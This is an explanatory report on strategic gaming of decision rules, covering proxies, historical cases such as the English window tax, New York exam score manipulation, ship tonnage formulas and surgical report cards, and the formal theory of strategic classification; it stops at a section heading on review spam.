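# Strategic gaming of algorithmic decisions by the people they assess

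## What counts as gaming a decision rule?

A decision rule is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a case into a decision. A statutory income limit for a benefit is one, and so is a bank's credit-scoring model. Search engines use decision rules to order web pages, and email providers use them to filter spam. Many of the people and firms being assessed change something about their case to get a better decision. Most writers call this gaming when the change succeeds but does not affect what the rule was meant to detect. Computer scientists study gaming as "strategic classification" and model it as a game between a party that publishes a classifier and a party that reacts to it. Legal scholars and sociologists have also written about gaming, and they do not all agree on what counts as gaming.

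### Why rule-makers use proxies

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but nobody can observe that on the day of the application, so the lender looks at things it can observe, such as income or the age of a credit account. Each of these is a feature, and a feature that stands in for a quality the rule-maker cares about but cannot observe is a proxy. The rule-maker is whoever sets the rule and bears the consequences of its mistakes, here the lender. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in the law-review article *The Algorithm Game*, argue that the only way to avoid proxies is to stop telling people apart and hand out the good by queue or lottery, as the United States does with its diversity visas. Anyone who wants to choose by merit, need or risk has to estimate, even when the quality looks concrete. For example, drink-driving laws target impairment, but the police measure alcohol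 in breath or blood, which is a very close but imperfect substitute.

A decision rule can also rely on one proxy to estimate another. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, describe a hypothetical model that helps a parole board decide whom to release. The records may misstate a prisoner's features, for instance because a clerk mistyped the number of arrests. The model can only estimate rearrest from those features, and rearrest is itself a proxy for whether the prisoner would commit a violent crime, which is what the board wants to know. A prisoner might be able to falsify a record or change the behaviour that a feature reflects, but cannot change the board's decision to use rearrest as its measure.

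*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), the paper that set out the formal theory, gives the best-known illustration. Children from homes with many books do better at school, so a school could include the number of books at home in its admission model. But books are cheap, so parents who learn that the number matters can buy many that nobody will read, and the number then no longer predicts school performance well.

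The pattern behind the example is real and large. Evans, Kelley and colleagues (2010), in *Family scholarly culture and educational success*, pooled surveys from 27 nations with over 70,000 respondents. Children from homes with many books got three more years of schooling than children from bookless homes, after allowing for their parents' education, occupation and class. Evans and colleagues interpreted the number of books as a sign of a way of life in which parents read and talk about what they have read. In Australia, where they had data on both, owning books and reading them correlated at 0.64, and only 2% of parents with 100 or more books never read. They also considered the low price of books an advantage of the measure, because most families can afford some and the size of a home library therefore reflects taste more than money. For an admissions office, the low price is a problem,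 because parents who want a school place could buy books just to improve their child's chances. The survey respondents had no such incentive, since they were recalling the home they lived in at 14 and had nothing to gain from their answers.

Researchers also disagree about what the number of books measures. Evans and colleagues used recollections, whereas Engzell (2021), in *What Do Books in the Home Proxy For?*, compared pupils' own reports with their parents'. Low achievers accumulated fewer books and also underestimated how many there were. Part of the correlation in such data therefore arises because school success affects how many books pupils have and report, rather than the reverse. A rule-maker can use a proxy for years without knowing why it works, and this does little harm until people start to change their behavior in response to the rule.

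### Gaming, improvement, fraud and error correction

Bambauer and Zarsky give the example of an insurer that estimates customers' health from their food purchases and fitness tracker data. If a customer starts exercising and eating better, both these features and the customer's health change, which is improvement. Buying carrots, leaving them uneaten and strapping the tracker to the dog is gaming, because it changes the features but not the customer's health. Improvement and gaming are easy to tell apart in extreme cases like these.

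Fraud means supplying false data, such as a degree the applicant never earned or an invented income on a tax return. Bambauer and Zarsky also mention Volkswagen, which sold some models with software that reported false emissions during inspections. In error correction, a person changes a feature because the rule is wrong about them. Cofone and Strandburg's example is a qualified job applicant who changes the name on an application because the employer built its model on past hiring decisions that were biased by race or sex. The new name leads the model to the correct answer.

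Writers differ on whether gaming includes lying. Hardt and colleagues keep the word for methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but give someone an advantage nobody intended. Bambauer and Zarsky also include cheating and rule-breaking. This report uses the wider sense, which includes fraud, and illegal conduct is labelled as such. One problem with the narrow sense is that a trick would stop being gaming once the rule-maker banned it in its terms of service, even though it worked exactly as before. The line between false data and odd behaviour is also blurry. The dog's tracker could count as a false report because the insurer assumes that the steps are the customer's, but the steps did happen and the tracker counted them correctly. Bambauer and Zarsky concede that reasonable people could classify it either way.

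The line between gaming and improvement is harder to draw, as credit scoring shows. Bambauer and Zarsky count it as gaming when people who hope to buy a home start using credit cards and dutifully pay them off, because doing so does not make them more responsible debtors. Cofone and Strandburg describe someone who learns what goes into a credit score, then pays debts on time and borrows little relative to salary. They say this "hardly can be described" as gaming, because the person has learned good financial behaviour from the disclosure. The two cases are not quite the same, but they overlap a good deal, and the disagreement is over an empirical question, whether people who adopt these habits for the sake of the score default less often afterwards.

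Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turn this observation into a definition. Take a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and suppose that applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the applicants have improved. If it is only that good engineers tend to contribute, the extra contributions leave their skill where it was. The data the company holds may look the same in both worlds. Write $Y$ for the quality the rule-maker cares about. The improvement that a rule $f$ brings about is then

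$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ after people respond to } f] - \mathbb{E}[Y].$$

Under this definition, a rule gives people an incentive to improve if $I(f)$ is above zero, and an incentive to game otherwise. Because $I(f)$ is an average, it can be above zero even when many people game the rule. Miller and colleagues also define a version for people with particular features.

Rule-makers cannot tell whether a rule will lead to gaming or improvement just by asking which of its features cause the quality being assessed and which are only effects of it. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the rule uses only an effect of the quality, yet people improve because changing the cause along with the effect is easier than changing the effect alone. Exams are probably an everyday example. A mark does not make anyone knowledgeable, but many students find it easier to learn the material than to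 cheat. Intuition can also mislead rule-makers. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not raise productivity, though it sounds as if it would.

One action can also be gaming for some people and improvement for others. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) point out that the classical models treat every response as cosmetic, and they instead estimate the probability that a response makes an unqualified person qualified. Suppose a training course raises applicants' chance of being qualified from 40% to 55%. Under their formula, a quarter of those who were unqualified are now qualified (15 percentage points out of 60), and the rest only look better on file. This relies on the strong assumption that the old statistical link between features and outcomes still holds after people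 change their features on purpose. That seems fair for coursework, but for books it would mean that a library in the attic does a child as much good as one the family reads. Shrivastava and colleagues themselves regard the assumption as best suited to real skills and credentials, not mere signals. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) instead treats a person's ability to change their features as part of what makes them qualified to begin with, so cheating and studying hard can both leave true qualification unchanged.

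Error correction is the category most open to abuse, since anyone who games a rule can claim that the rule was unfair. Cofone and Strandburg discuss a hard case in which a prisoner lies about a drug addiction. Given the truth, the parole model would correctly predict rearrest, because the prisoner is likely to be arrested again for a non-violent drug offence. But the parole board only wants to hold people who would be violent, so the lie gives the model false data and still leads to the decision the board would have wanted. Bambauer and Zarsky accept that gaming can improve accuracy, but only in rare cases, while Cofone and Strandburg give the possibility much more weight. How often gaming improves accuracy must depend on how often the rule is wrong about people before anyone games it.

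Whether something counts as gaming can depend on who is judging. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that "gaming" tends to mean bad and "improvement" good, usually from the point of view of whoever operates the system. Bambauer and Zarsky try to use "gaming" neutrally, and suspect that people will call the same manoeuvre shrewd when a wealthy family does it and cheating when a poor one does. Their list of gamers includes high-school students who take a crash course for the SAT, an American college admission test.

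### Who games, and who deserves a yes

The assessed person, meaning the person or firm whose case the rule decides, often has help. The SAT student has a tutor, and websites have search engine optimisation consultants. Ziewitz, in *Interrupting Platforms*, calls this consulting trade a "shadow industry". It helps businesses, activists and individuals to appear in search results or stay out of them, and has recently extended its services to chatbots. An intermediary can learn a rule once and sell that knowledge to many clients, so people who could not have worked out the rule themselves can still game it if they can pay.

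Officials inside a system can game it too, because they often record the features. New Zealand set its hospitals a six-hour target for emergency department stays. Staff in some districts discharged patients to short-stay units that existed only in name, or recorded stays as over while patients were still waiting. Here the hospital, rather than the patient, is the assessed party, and it also keeps the records used to assess it.

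People who game a decision rule may be opponents of the organization using it, but they may also share its goals. Spammers are opponents, since every spam message that gets through is a loss to the email provider. Early research on classifiers under attack assumed a zero-sum game of this kind, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues considered this assumption a poor fit for decisions about people, since a good college and a good student both gain when the student gets in, though their own experiment was on review spam. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) describes a case with even less conflict, in which users adjust what a recommendation system knows about them because they want its predictions to be right.

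Most borrowers, students and job applicants are somewhere in between. They want a yes whether or not they merit it, and the many who do merit it game as well. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a firm that expects gaming and therefore raises its threshold, the score needed for a yes. Unqualified people then game less and qualified people game more, presumably because their honest scores may no longer be enough. Similarly, Bambauer and Zarsky mention drivers who, drunk or sober, stay off the main streets on New Year's Eve to avoid police checkpoints. Counting the people who game a rule therefore doesn't directly measure the damage, and a rule-maker also needs to know how many of them got a decision they should not have had.

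### Transparent and fixed rules

How easily people can game a rule depends heavily on how transparent and how fixed it is. A rule is transparent to the extent that the people it assesses can find out which features it uses and how each one affects the decision. It is fixed to the extent that the same features keep producing the same decision across cases and over time.

Real systems have both properties to varying degrees. Cofone and Strandburg note that banks and credit bureaus disclose the features they use but not the exact weights. A borrower then knows that debt matters but not how much of it to pay off, or whether some other change would help more. Rule-makers also can't fully control how transparent their rules are. Hardt and colleagues warn that details leak, and that outsiders can often work out a secret rule from its decisions.

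Rules also differ in how fixed they are. A statute stands until a legislature amends it, while a company can refit a fraud model to new data at any time or add some randomness to the results. Until it is modified, however, a model returns the same answer to the same data every time. Cofone and Strandburg contrast this with an interviewer who notices that every candidate has started wearing a suit and stops giving credit for suits. If a secret rule never changes, each decision remains a valid clue to it, and people who share their results for long enough will learn much of what the rule-maker tried to hide.

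None of this mentions artificial intelligence, and most of it would apply to a clerk with a printed checklist. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that human assessors also rely on proxies, including some they could not name, but think that the rigidity of machines makes systematic gaming easier. Cofone and Strandburg call gaming "neither new nor exclusive to machine learning algorithms". They grant that one gameable model can spoil as many decisions as a whole staff of gullible officials, but argue that complicated models are usually harder to game than simple ones. The attic full of unread books would fool both the clerk and the model. It is unclear how far that example generalises, and so whether exploitability is a property of AI or of rules.

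## Did people game fixed rules before AI?

How people responded to rules that involved no machine learning is a better test of whether exploitability arrived with AI than the attic full of unread books, which is a thought experiment. Numbers are available for four cases: an English tax on windows, New York's high-school exams, British formulas for the size of a ship, and published death rates for heart surgery. Some of the most popular stories about gaming lack such data. For example, the story that a bounty on cobras in colonial Delhi led people to breed them circulates without evidence from the time and should be treated as a legend.

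### The window tax

In 1696 William III introduced a tax on English houses, which rose with the number of windows. Parliament wanted to tax wealth, so it used windows to estimate a house's value, and that value to estimate the occupant's means. Collectors could count windows from the street, whereas an earlier tax on hearths had required them to go indoors and count fireplaces, which people resented. The proxy was crude even before anyone responded to it. Adam Smith observed that a country house renting for £10 might have more windows than a London house renting for £500.

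*The Window Tax* (Oates and Schwab, 2015) uses local tax records to see how people responded. Under the rates Parliament set in 1747, a house with nine windows or fewer paid no window tax. A house with 10 to 14 windows paid 6 pence for every window, including the first nine, so the tenth window added 5 shillings to the bill. (A shilling was 12 pence, and the average income was a little under £20, or 400 shillings, a year.) The rate per window rose again at 15 and 20 windows. The table shows the tax on either side of each step and the share of houses found there, in a sample of 496 houses from 1747 to 1757, most of them in the market town of Ludlow.

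| Windows | Tax at that number | Tax with one more window | Houses with one fewer | Houses with exactly that number | Houses with one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | nothing | 5s | 4.2% | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| 14 | 7s | 11s 3d | 6.0% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 19 | 14s 3d | 20s | 3.4% | 6.5% | 1.0% |

In 1761 Parliament extended the window tax to houses with eight or nine windows, which made seven the highest untaxed number. In a sample of 170 houses from the next few years, 27.4% had exactly seven windows and 2.9% had eight. Only 3.0% of the earlier sample had seven, and a preference among builders for nine windows would not explain the increase. The later houses were in Wiltshire and Hampshire, so the comparison does not follow the same owners over time, but local taste is unlikely to have matched the new tax schedule by chance. Oates and Schwab also quote the historian Dorothy George, who reported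 that when the tax was extended to seven-window houses in 1766, the number of houses in England and Wales with exactly seven fell by nearly two-thirds.

Some of the response was fraud. Owners boarded up windows until the collector had gone, or put a few sacks of grain in a living room and passed it off as a storeroom. The 1747 act fined owners 20 shillings for each window they reopened without notice, which was 20 to 40 times the tax on it. Oates and Schwab trust the later counts more for that reason. Most of the response they measured was therefore probably a real loss of windows, though the owners were as rich as before.

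Oates and Schwab simulated 1,000 households, using a model tuned to the Ludlow-era data. The average simulated household had 14.1 windows with the tax and would have had 16.2 without it. Because of the tax, about 30% of households chose a number of windows just below a point where the tax rose. Oates and Schwab call the estimate rough. It also leaves out who lost daylight. In city tenements, landlords paid the tax and tenants lived with the bricked-up windows.

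### How a pile-up gives manipulation away

Economists call an unnatural pile-up of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold "bunching". Most quantities vary smoothly across a population. If plenty of houses have 13 windows and plenty have 15, roughly as many should have 14, unless something other than householders' needs makes 14 special. An investigator can fit a smooth curve to the cases well away from the threshold, use it to estimate how many should lie near the threshold, and compare that with the actual number, all without knowing which individual cases are false. If people have moved across the threshold, the surplus on the favourable side should be about as large as the shortfall on the other.

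Bunching alone doesn't show who made the change, or how. Oates and Schwab mention French conscription records in which the statistician Stephen Stigler found too few men measuring between 1.57 and 1.597 metres and too many just below 1.57, the minimum height for the Imperial army. Either some men stooped or someone wrote down the wrong number, and we can't tell which from the heights alone. More recent examples are ambiguous in the same way, such as the bunching in Colombia's poverty score and in cash deposits just below the thresholds at which banks must report them.

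### Teachers who lifted exam scores

Researchers could work out who gamed New York's Regents exams. Students must pass these exams in five core subjects to graduate from high school. Scores, a proxy for what students know, run from 0 to 100. The Regents diploma requires at least 65, and older cohorts could earn a lesser diploma with 55. For many years teachers marked the papers from their own school, and the state required them to re-mark maths and science papers that scored between 60 and 64.

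Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), examined 1.6 million core exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a curve to the number of exams at each score, leaving out the scores near the thresholds. Write $F_s$ for the actual share of exams with score $s$, and $\hat F_s$ for the share that the curve predicts. Let $c$ be the threshold, $m$ the lowest score from which a marker could plausibly lift a paper over it, and $u$ the highest score on which a lifted paper could land. The estimated share of exams that markers manipulated is then

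$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_{s=m}^{c-1}\left(\hat F_s - F_s\right) + \sum_{s=c}^{u}\left(F_s - \hat F_s\right)\right].$$

The sum on the left counts the exams missing from below the threshold, and the sum on the right counts the surplus at or just above it. Both are noisy estimates of how many exams were moved over the threshold, so Dee and colleagues averaged them. They concluded that teachers had raised the scores on about 6% of all core exams, and on about 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short.

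Students could hardly have done this, because only the markers had the charts that converted raw marks into final scores. The state's tests for younger pupils also had high-stakes thresholds, but the state marked those centrally, and the distribution of scores was smooth around the thresholds. The best evidence comes from two reforms. In 2011 the state's Board of Regents told schools to stop re-marking papers that had just failed, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 it gave the marking to teachers from other schools, and manipulation disappeared.

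Pressure on schools to produce good results doesn't appear to explain why teachers raised marks. Teachers lifted 60% of marginal papers in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city accountability schemes began, and 42% afterwards. In a randomised trial of performance pay, the rate was slightly lower in the schools that could earn bonuses (41%) than in the control schools (44%). Dee and colleagues think that most teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. Teachers seem to have been selective, since within the same school they were less likely to help students with poor records of behaviour.

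Marking is imprecise, and some students who scored 63 surely deserved 65, but the teachers corrected only the errors that hurt a student, and only as far as the threshold. Dee and colleagues remark that defending this as error correction is just another way of describing manipulation. A raised score increased a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10, probably because students who would have retaken an introductory course went on without having mastered it.

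### Ships built to fit a formula

A rule can distort behaviour without having any threshold, and then there is no pile-up to look for. British shipping is the classic example. Hermance (1920), in *Rules for Calculating Tonnage*, traces the word "tonnage" to the tun, a cask of wine, because the earliest way of measuring a ship was to count the casks it could carry. That is close to measuring the quality itself. Governments later calculated tonnage from a few dimensions of the hull and charged customs and other dues on the result. The Naval Marine Archive dates the best-known British formula to 1773, and it remained the legal rule until 1836. With length $L$ and breadth $B$ in feet, it was

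$$\text{tonnage} = \frac{\left(L - \tfrac{3}{5}B\right) \times B \times \tfrac{1}{2}B}{94}.$$

The tonnage formula leaves out depth and uses half the breadth instead. It puts a hull 100 feet long and 25 feet broad at 283 tons. If the hull is narrowed to 20 feet and made a quarter deeper, the product of length, breadth and depth stays the same, but the tonnage drops to 187 and the dues fall by about a third.

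Shipowners noticed that they could game the tonnage formula. According to the *Tonnage* entry in the 1860 Encyclopaedia Britannica, parliamentary returns showed that British merchant ships could carry on average a third more weight than their registered tonnage. The entry describes the ships as "little more than oblong boxes", too unstable to carry the sail they needed to keep off a coast in a gale. It attributes wrecks along the coasts to the formula and cites a loss of six ships every four days. This loss rate is weak evidence, since ships sank for many reasons and the entry gives no figure for a comparable fleet under a different rule.

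The entry also reports that after a new law in 1854, ships became shallower for their breadth and also longer, with a length of 5 times the breadth instead of 3½. Counting depth would be expected to make hulls shallower. The longer, slimmer shape is harder to explain, because the old formula squared the breadth and so should already have pushed owners towards slim ships. Iron and steam were changing ship design in the same decades, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the law. The formula created a clear incentive and contemporaries agreed on how owners responded, but nobody measured the effect as carefully as Oates and Schwab measured theirs.

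Finding a better rule was difficult. An earlier version of the entry, Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Tonnage* of 1842, describes how people could get round most of the alternatives. If dues depended on a ship's total weight, owners would build flimsy ships. If they depended on how deep the ship sat in the water, owners could conceal or falsify the draught. If they depended on internal space, measured at fixed points, builders would shape the hull around those points. Parliament chose internal space in 1836, and builders shaped their hulls accordingly. They could also put accommodation on deck in structures that fell outside the legal terms "poop" and "half-deck".

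The 1854 law required surveyors to measure many cross-sections of the hull, and the 1860 entry declared that evasion by changing a ship's shape was now impossible. That may have been true, but owners found other ways to lower their ships' tonnage. Shipping Wonders of the World describes later ships with shelter decks that were technically open to the sea, through "tonnage openings" that the crew could close with wooden covers, so the space below might be exempt. Hermance's article in the Marine Review (1920) says that shipbuilders kept describing their ships by the old formula after the law had dropped it, and so kept building deep, dangerous hulls that looked roomy for their tonnage.

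Historians tell a similar story about the fluyt, a Dutch cargo ship with a bulging hull and a narrow deck. The Deutsches Historisches Museum's *Ship types* links the design partly to the Danish toll on ships passing through the Øresund, which until 1669 depended mainly on deck area. The shape also gave the fluyt a large hold and a shallow draught, which were useful even without a toll, so it is weaker evidence of gaming.

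### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

The heart surgery case is the closest of the four to a modern scoring model. In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. These "report cards" used deaths as a proxy for the quality of care. Analysts adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been, but only for what was in the records. A surgeon who saw that a patient was frailer than the records showed could protect the published death rate by declining to operate.

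Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested for this by comparing the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states over the same years, using records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. They looked separately at bypass patients and heart attack patients. Surgeons usually have time to decide whether to perform a bypass, so they can choose whom they operate on. Heart attack patients arrive as emergencies, and hospitals have little say in which ones they treat. If the report cards led surgeons to avoid sicker patients, the bypass patients should have become healthier on average, while the heart attack patients should not have.

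Dranove and colleagues measured prior illness by what hospitals had spent on a patient in the year before admission. Between 1990 and 1994, this figure fell by 7% for bypass patients in the two states with report cards and barely changed in the rest of the country. For heart attack patients, it rose by 8 to 9% in both groups of states. In the full analysis, the report cards accounted for a fall of about 4 to 5% in bypass patients' prior illness. Surgeons also performed more bypasses on heart attack patients, but the increase was confined to the healthier ones.

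Outcomes worsened for the sicker patients. Among heart attack patients who had already been in hospital in the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by roughly 2 percentage points, compared with a usual rate of about 9%. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because one version of the analysis shows a clear increase and another shows none.

Among people who had the operation, deaths within a year fell by about 1 percentage point. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to the change in who got surgery. They also cite a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards. Earlier researchers had used similar figures to argue that the report cards improved care.

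Alongside the gaming, teaching hospitals in the two states treated a growing share of the sicker heart attack patients, so the published figures may have helped patients who needed the best hospitals to reach them. Dranove and colleagues caution that they observed only the first few years, and that surgeons might improve their skills later. They also suggest that states could report on everyone with a given illness instead of everyone who had a given operation, which would make it harder for surgeons to influence who is counted. The study covers only two states, and its findings depend on the assumption that nothing else changed the treatment of heart patients there at the same time, although the main results held when the two states were compared only with their neighbours.

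### What made these rules easy to game

In every case, the people who gamed the rule could change the proxy much more easily than the quality it stood for. People could have a window bricked up to save 5 shillings in tax, but nobody would give up a fortune to save that amount. The change only had to be easy for the person who decided to make it, even if it harmed others. Sailors suffered much of the harm from badly shaped hulls, and patients suffered the harm from surgeons' caution.

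People gamed fixed rules both with and without published thresholds. The window tax and the Regents exams had thresholds, which concentrated the gaming among cases close to the line. A teacher had no reason to change the score of a paper that got 30 or 90. The tonnage formula and the report cards had no thresholds, so almost any shipowner or surgeon could gain something from a small change. Gaming is much easier to detect afterwards when there is a threshold.

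The cases differ most in who did the manipulating. Householders, shipowners and surgeons changed features of their own cases, while in New York the graders changed the scores of students who may never have asked them to. The graders' discretion made this possible, and the Board of Regents ended it without moving the threshold, by giving the papers to teachers who did not know the students. Having a person apply the rule evidently does not guarantee against gaming, since window-tax assessors, too, often took bribes.

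### Campbell, Goodhart and Lucas

In the mid-1970s three scholars, working on different problems, each made a general claim about why such rules go wrong. The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, argued that the more they use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Both happened when American police forces came under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. The statistic became unreliable because some forces did not record complaints until they had solved them. Sentencing also became less fair, because some burglars got lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, possibly including ones they had not committed.

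Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but he made one good comparison. Chicago's elections had many precautions against fraud and its census had hardly any, yet people trusted the census more. He thought this was because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while little had depended on the census until recently.

The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". This became known as Goodhart's law. Central banks had begun to base policy on measures of the money supply because these had moved predictably with the rest of the economy. The relationships then broke down, most dramatically for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart later described his remark as a humorous throwaway line. The law concerns relationships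 in data and can hold even when nobody cheats.

The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a paraphrase that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published in 1997 in an article about audits of British universities. It is broader than the original and, taken literally, too strong for the cases above. Teachers left about 94% of Regents exams alone, and more than half of the houses in the 1747–1757 sample did not sit just below a tax step. Gaming made those measures worse, and much worse near the thresholds, but not worthless. The bypass death rates fit the slogan better, since they improved while care for the sickest patients got worse.

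In a 1976 critique, the American economist Robert Lucas objected to fitting a model to past economic data and then using it to predict the effects of a new policy. He argued that the patterns in such data reflect choices people made under the policies they expected at the time. If the policy changes, so will the choices, and predictions based on the old patterns will be unreliable. For example, unemployment may have been low in years of high inflation, but if a government deliberately raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms will come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly. The argument assumes only that people respond sensibly to their circumstances, so it applies even without a proxy or dishonesty. It is also less fatalistic than the popular slogan, because if the responses are systematic, someone who knows what people want and what they would give up under each option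 can, in principle, predict what they will do before the policy changes.

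## How does strategic classification model gaming?

Strategic classification applies Lucas's reasoning to yes-or-no decisions. Most papers on it start from the game that Hardt and colleagues set out and change one of its assumptions.

### Jury and Contestant

Hardt and colleagues call the rule-maker Jury and the assessed person Contestant. Each person is described by a list of features $x$, and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ describes how common each list is. The true classification $h(x)$ is $+1$ if a person with features $x$ is qualified and $-1$ if not. The manipulation cost $c(x,y)$ is the money, time or risk involved when a person with features $x$ presents features $y$ instead.

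Jury moves first and publishes a classifier $f$, which accepts ($+1$) or rejects ($-1$) every possible list of features. Contestant studies $f$ and changes $x$ to $\Delta(x)$, which may be the same as $x$. The payoffs are

$$\text{Jury: } \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[h(x)=f(\Delta(x))\right] \qquad \text{Contestant: } \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[f(\Delta(x))-c(x,\Delta(x))\right].$$

Jury sees only the changed features, but its payoff depends on classifying people correctly by their original ones. Accepting an unqualified person who gamed their features therefore counts as a mistake, while accepting a qualified person who did the same does not. Jury's payoff doesn't include the money or effort people put into gaming.

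Rejection is worth $-1$ to Contestant and acceptance $+1$, so changing a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. Someone whom $f$ already accepts has no reason to move. Someone whom $f$ rejects finds the accepted $y$ with the lowest cost $c(x,y)$ and moves there if that cost is below 2. If the cost is exactly 2, the person gains nothing by moving, and the model assumes that they stay put. This choice is the person's best response. The number 2 only sets the unit of cost. If a school place is worth £10,000 to an applicant, a cost of 0.1 means £500.

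Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. Jury works out who would end up accepted under each rule it might publish, then picks the rule that classifies the most people correctly.

### A school that expects gaming

Suppose a school wants applicants whose quality is at least 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Applicants are spread evenly over the scale, so 40% of them qualify. The school sees a score that equals an applicant's quality unless the applicant games it. Raising the score costs the applicant 0.1 per point, and no applicant will accept a total cost of 2 or more, so the most an applicant will add is just under 20 points.

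| Published threshold | Who gets in | Wrong decisions | Who buys points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | everyone above 40 | 20% | unqualified applicants from 40 to 60 |
| 70 | everyone above 50 | 10% | applicants from 50 to 70, half of them qualified |
| 80 | everyone above 60 | none | qualified applicants from 60 to 80 |
| 90 | everyone above 70 | 10% | qualified applicants from 70 to 90 |

A threshold of 80 gets every decision right, because the applicants who can reach it are exactly those the school wants. But half of the qualified applicants now have to buy points, and they spend 1 on average, which is half of what the place is worth to them. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) shows more generally that a rule-maker that knows how each person will respond can in principle shift the threshold and lose no accuracy to gaming, but that this calculation leaves out what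 people pay.

The school in this example must also commit to its threshold, because 80 works only if applicants believe that the school will stick to it. Once applicants have responded to a threshold of 80, the school could lower it to 60 and still make no mistakes, since nobody below 60 has moved. But if applicants expected that change, those between 60 and 80 would save their money and those between 40 and 60 would buy their way up to 60.

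Raising the threshold also stops working when gaming is too easy. If scores cannot exceed 100 and each point has a cost of 0.04, applicants can add nearly 50 points, so even a threshold of 100 admits everyone who starts above 50. At a cost of 0.02 per point, practically anyone can reach 100. The school would then be most accurate if it admitted nobody, although it would wrongly reject the 40% who qualify. Hardt and colleagues use the term "strategic maximum" for the best accuracy that any published rule can achieve after people respond. A strategy-robust rule, which is trained to be accurate after people respond, cannot exceed this maximum, which may be far from perfect accuracy.

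### Why separable costs make the problem easy

A real school looks at many features and doesn't know $h$, so it has to learn a rule from past cases. Hardt and colleagues define a second version of the game, in which Jury knows the manipulation cost but has only a sample of people's original features and true classifications. Whether Jury can find a nearly optimal rule in a reasonable time depends on the form of the cost function.

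The easy form is a separable cost,

$$c(x,y)=\max\{0,\; c_2(y)-c_1(x)\}.$$

In the simplest case, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the same function. It assigns a value to each set of features, regardless of how a person came to have them, and the cost of moving from one set to another is the difference between their values. A family with 50 books that wants to look like a family with 100 pays for 50 more books.

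Everyone whom a classifier rejects will aim for the accepted features with the lowest price, however intricate the classifier is. A person ends up accepted if $c_1(x)$ is more than that lowest price minus 2, so the lowest price is the only property of the classifier that affects the outcome. Jury can therefore replace any classifier with a rule that accepts anyone whose features are worth at least some amount $t$, and the same people will get in. Jury then only has to choose $t$. The algorithm tries roughly one value of $t$ for each person in the sample, counts the mistakes that would remain after everyone had responded, and keeps the value that gives the fewest.

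The algorithm is efficient even when $h$ is too complicated for any efficient method to learn. People's responses erase the fine detail of any classifier, so Jury gains nothing from learning the detail of $h$. However, even the optimal classifier may perform poorly. If qualified and unqualified people start from features that are equally hard to obtain, no published rule can tell them apart.

Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, explain the same result by measuring how flexible a set of rules remains once people respond. They use the largest number of cases that the rules can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible combination. With separable costs, this number never exceeds 2, whichever rules the rule-maker considers, and rules with so little flexibility take few examples to learn. Their model also allows people to want different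 outcomes. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, some people with paid leave wanted to qualify for a test, while some without it preferred not to be tested because they feared losing income.

When costs are separable and each feature has a fixed price per unit, only the change in total price counts. An applicant could therefore sell some books, spend the proceeds on a tutor, and change both features at no cost. The best rule then weights features by how expensive they are to change, not by how well they predict quality. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) calls the separability assumption "somewhat restrictive" and, like other recent work, measures cost by the distance between the old features and the new ones.

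### Why general costs make it hard

Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard for general costs. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. Finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard even if costs behave like ordinary distances and Jury already knows who is qualified.

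In the proof, moving from one set of features to another has a cost of either 1.5, which a person would accept in order to get in, or 2.5, which is too high. Each person therefore has a list of sets they would be willing to move to, and the lists differ, so no single set is the easiest for everyone to reach. If Jury accepts a set, everyone who can reach it gets in, qualified or not. Many of those people could also reach other sets, so whether Jury should accept one set depends on which others it accepts. Hardt and colleagues construct a population in which choosing the best combination amounts to determining whether some assignment of true and false can satisfy a long list of conditions at once. Some later theory, such as *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), drops numerical costs and works directly with the lists of reachable sets, which together are called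 a manipulation graph.

The hardness result concerns worst-case populations, and it rules out only approximations whose error shrinks as the population grows. A school might still be able to get within a percentage point of the optimum. Hardt and colleagues also extend their algorithm to an intermediate case, in which people can choose between several routes, such as buying books or paying a tutor, each with its own separable cost, but the running time grows exponentially with the number of routes.

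### The test on review spam

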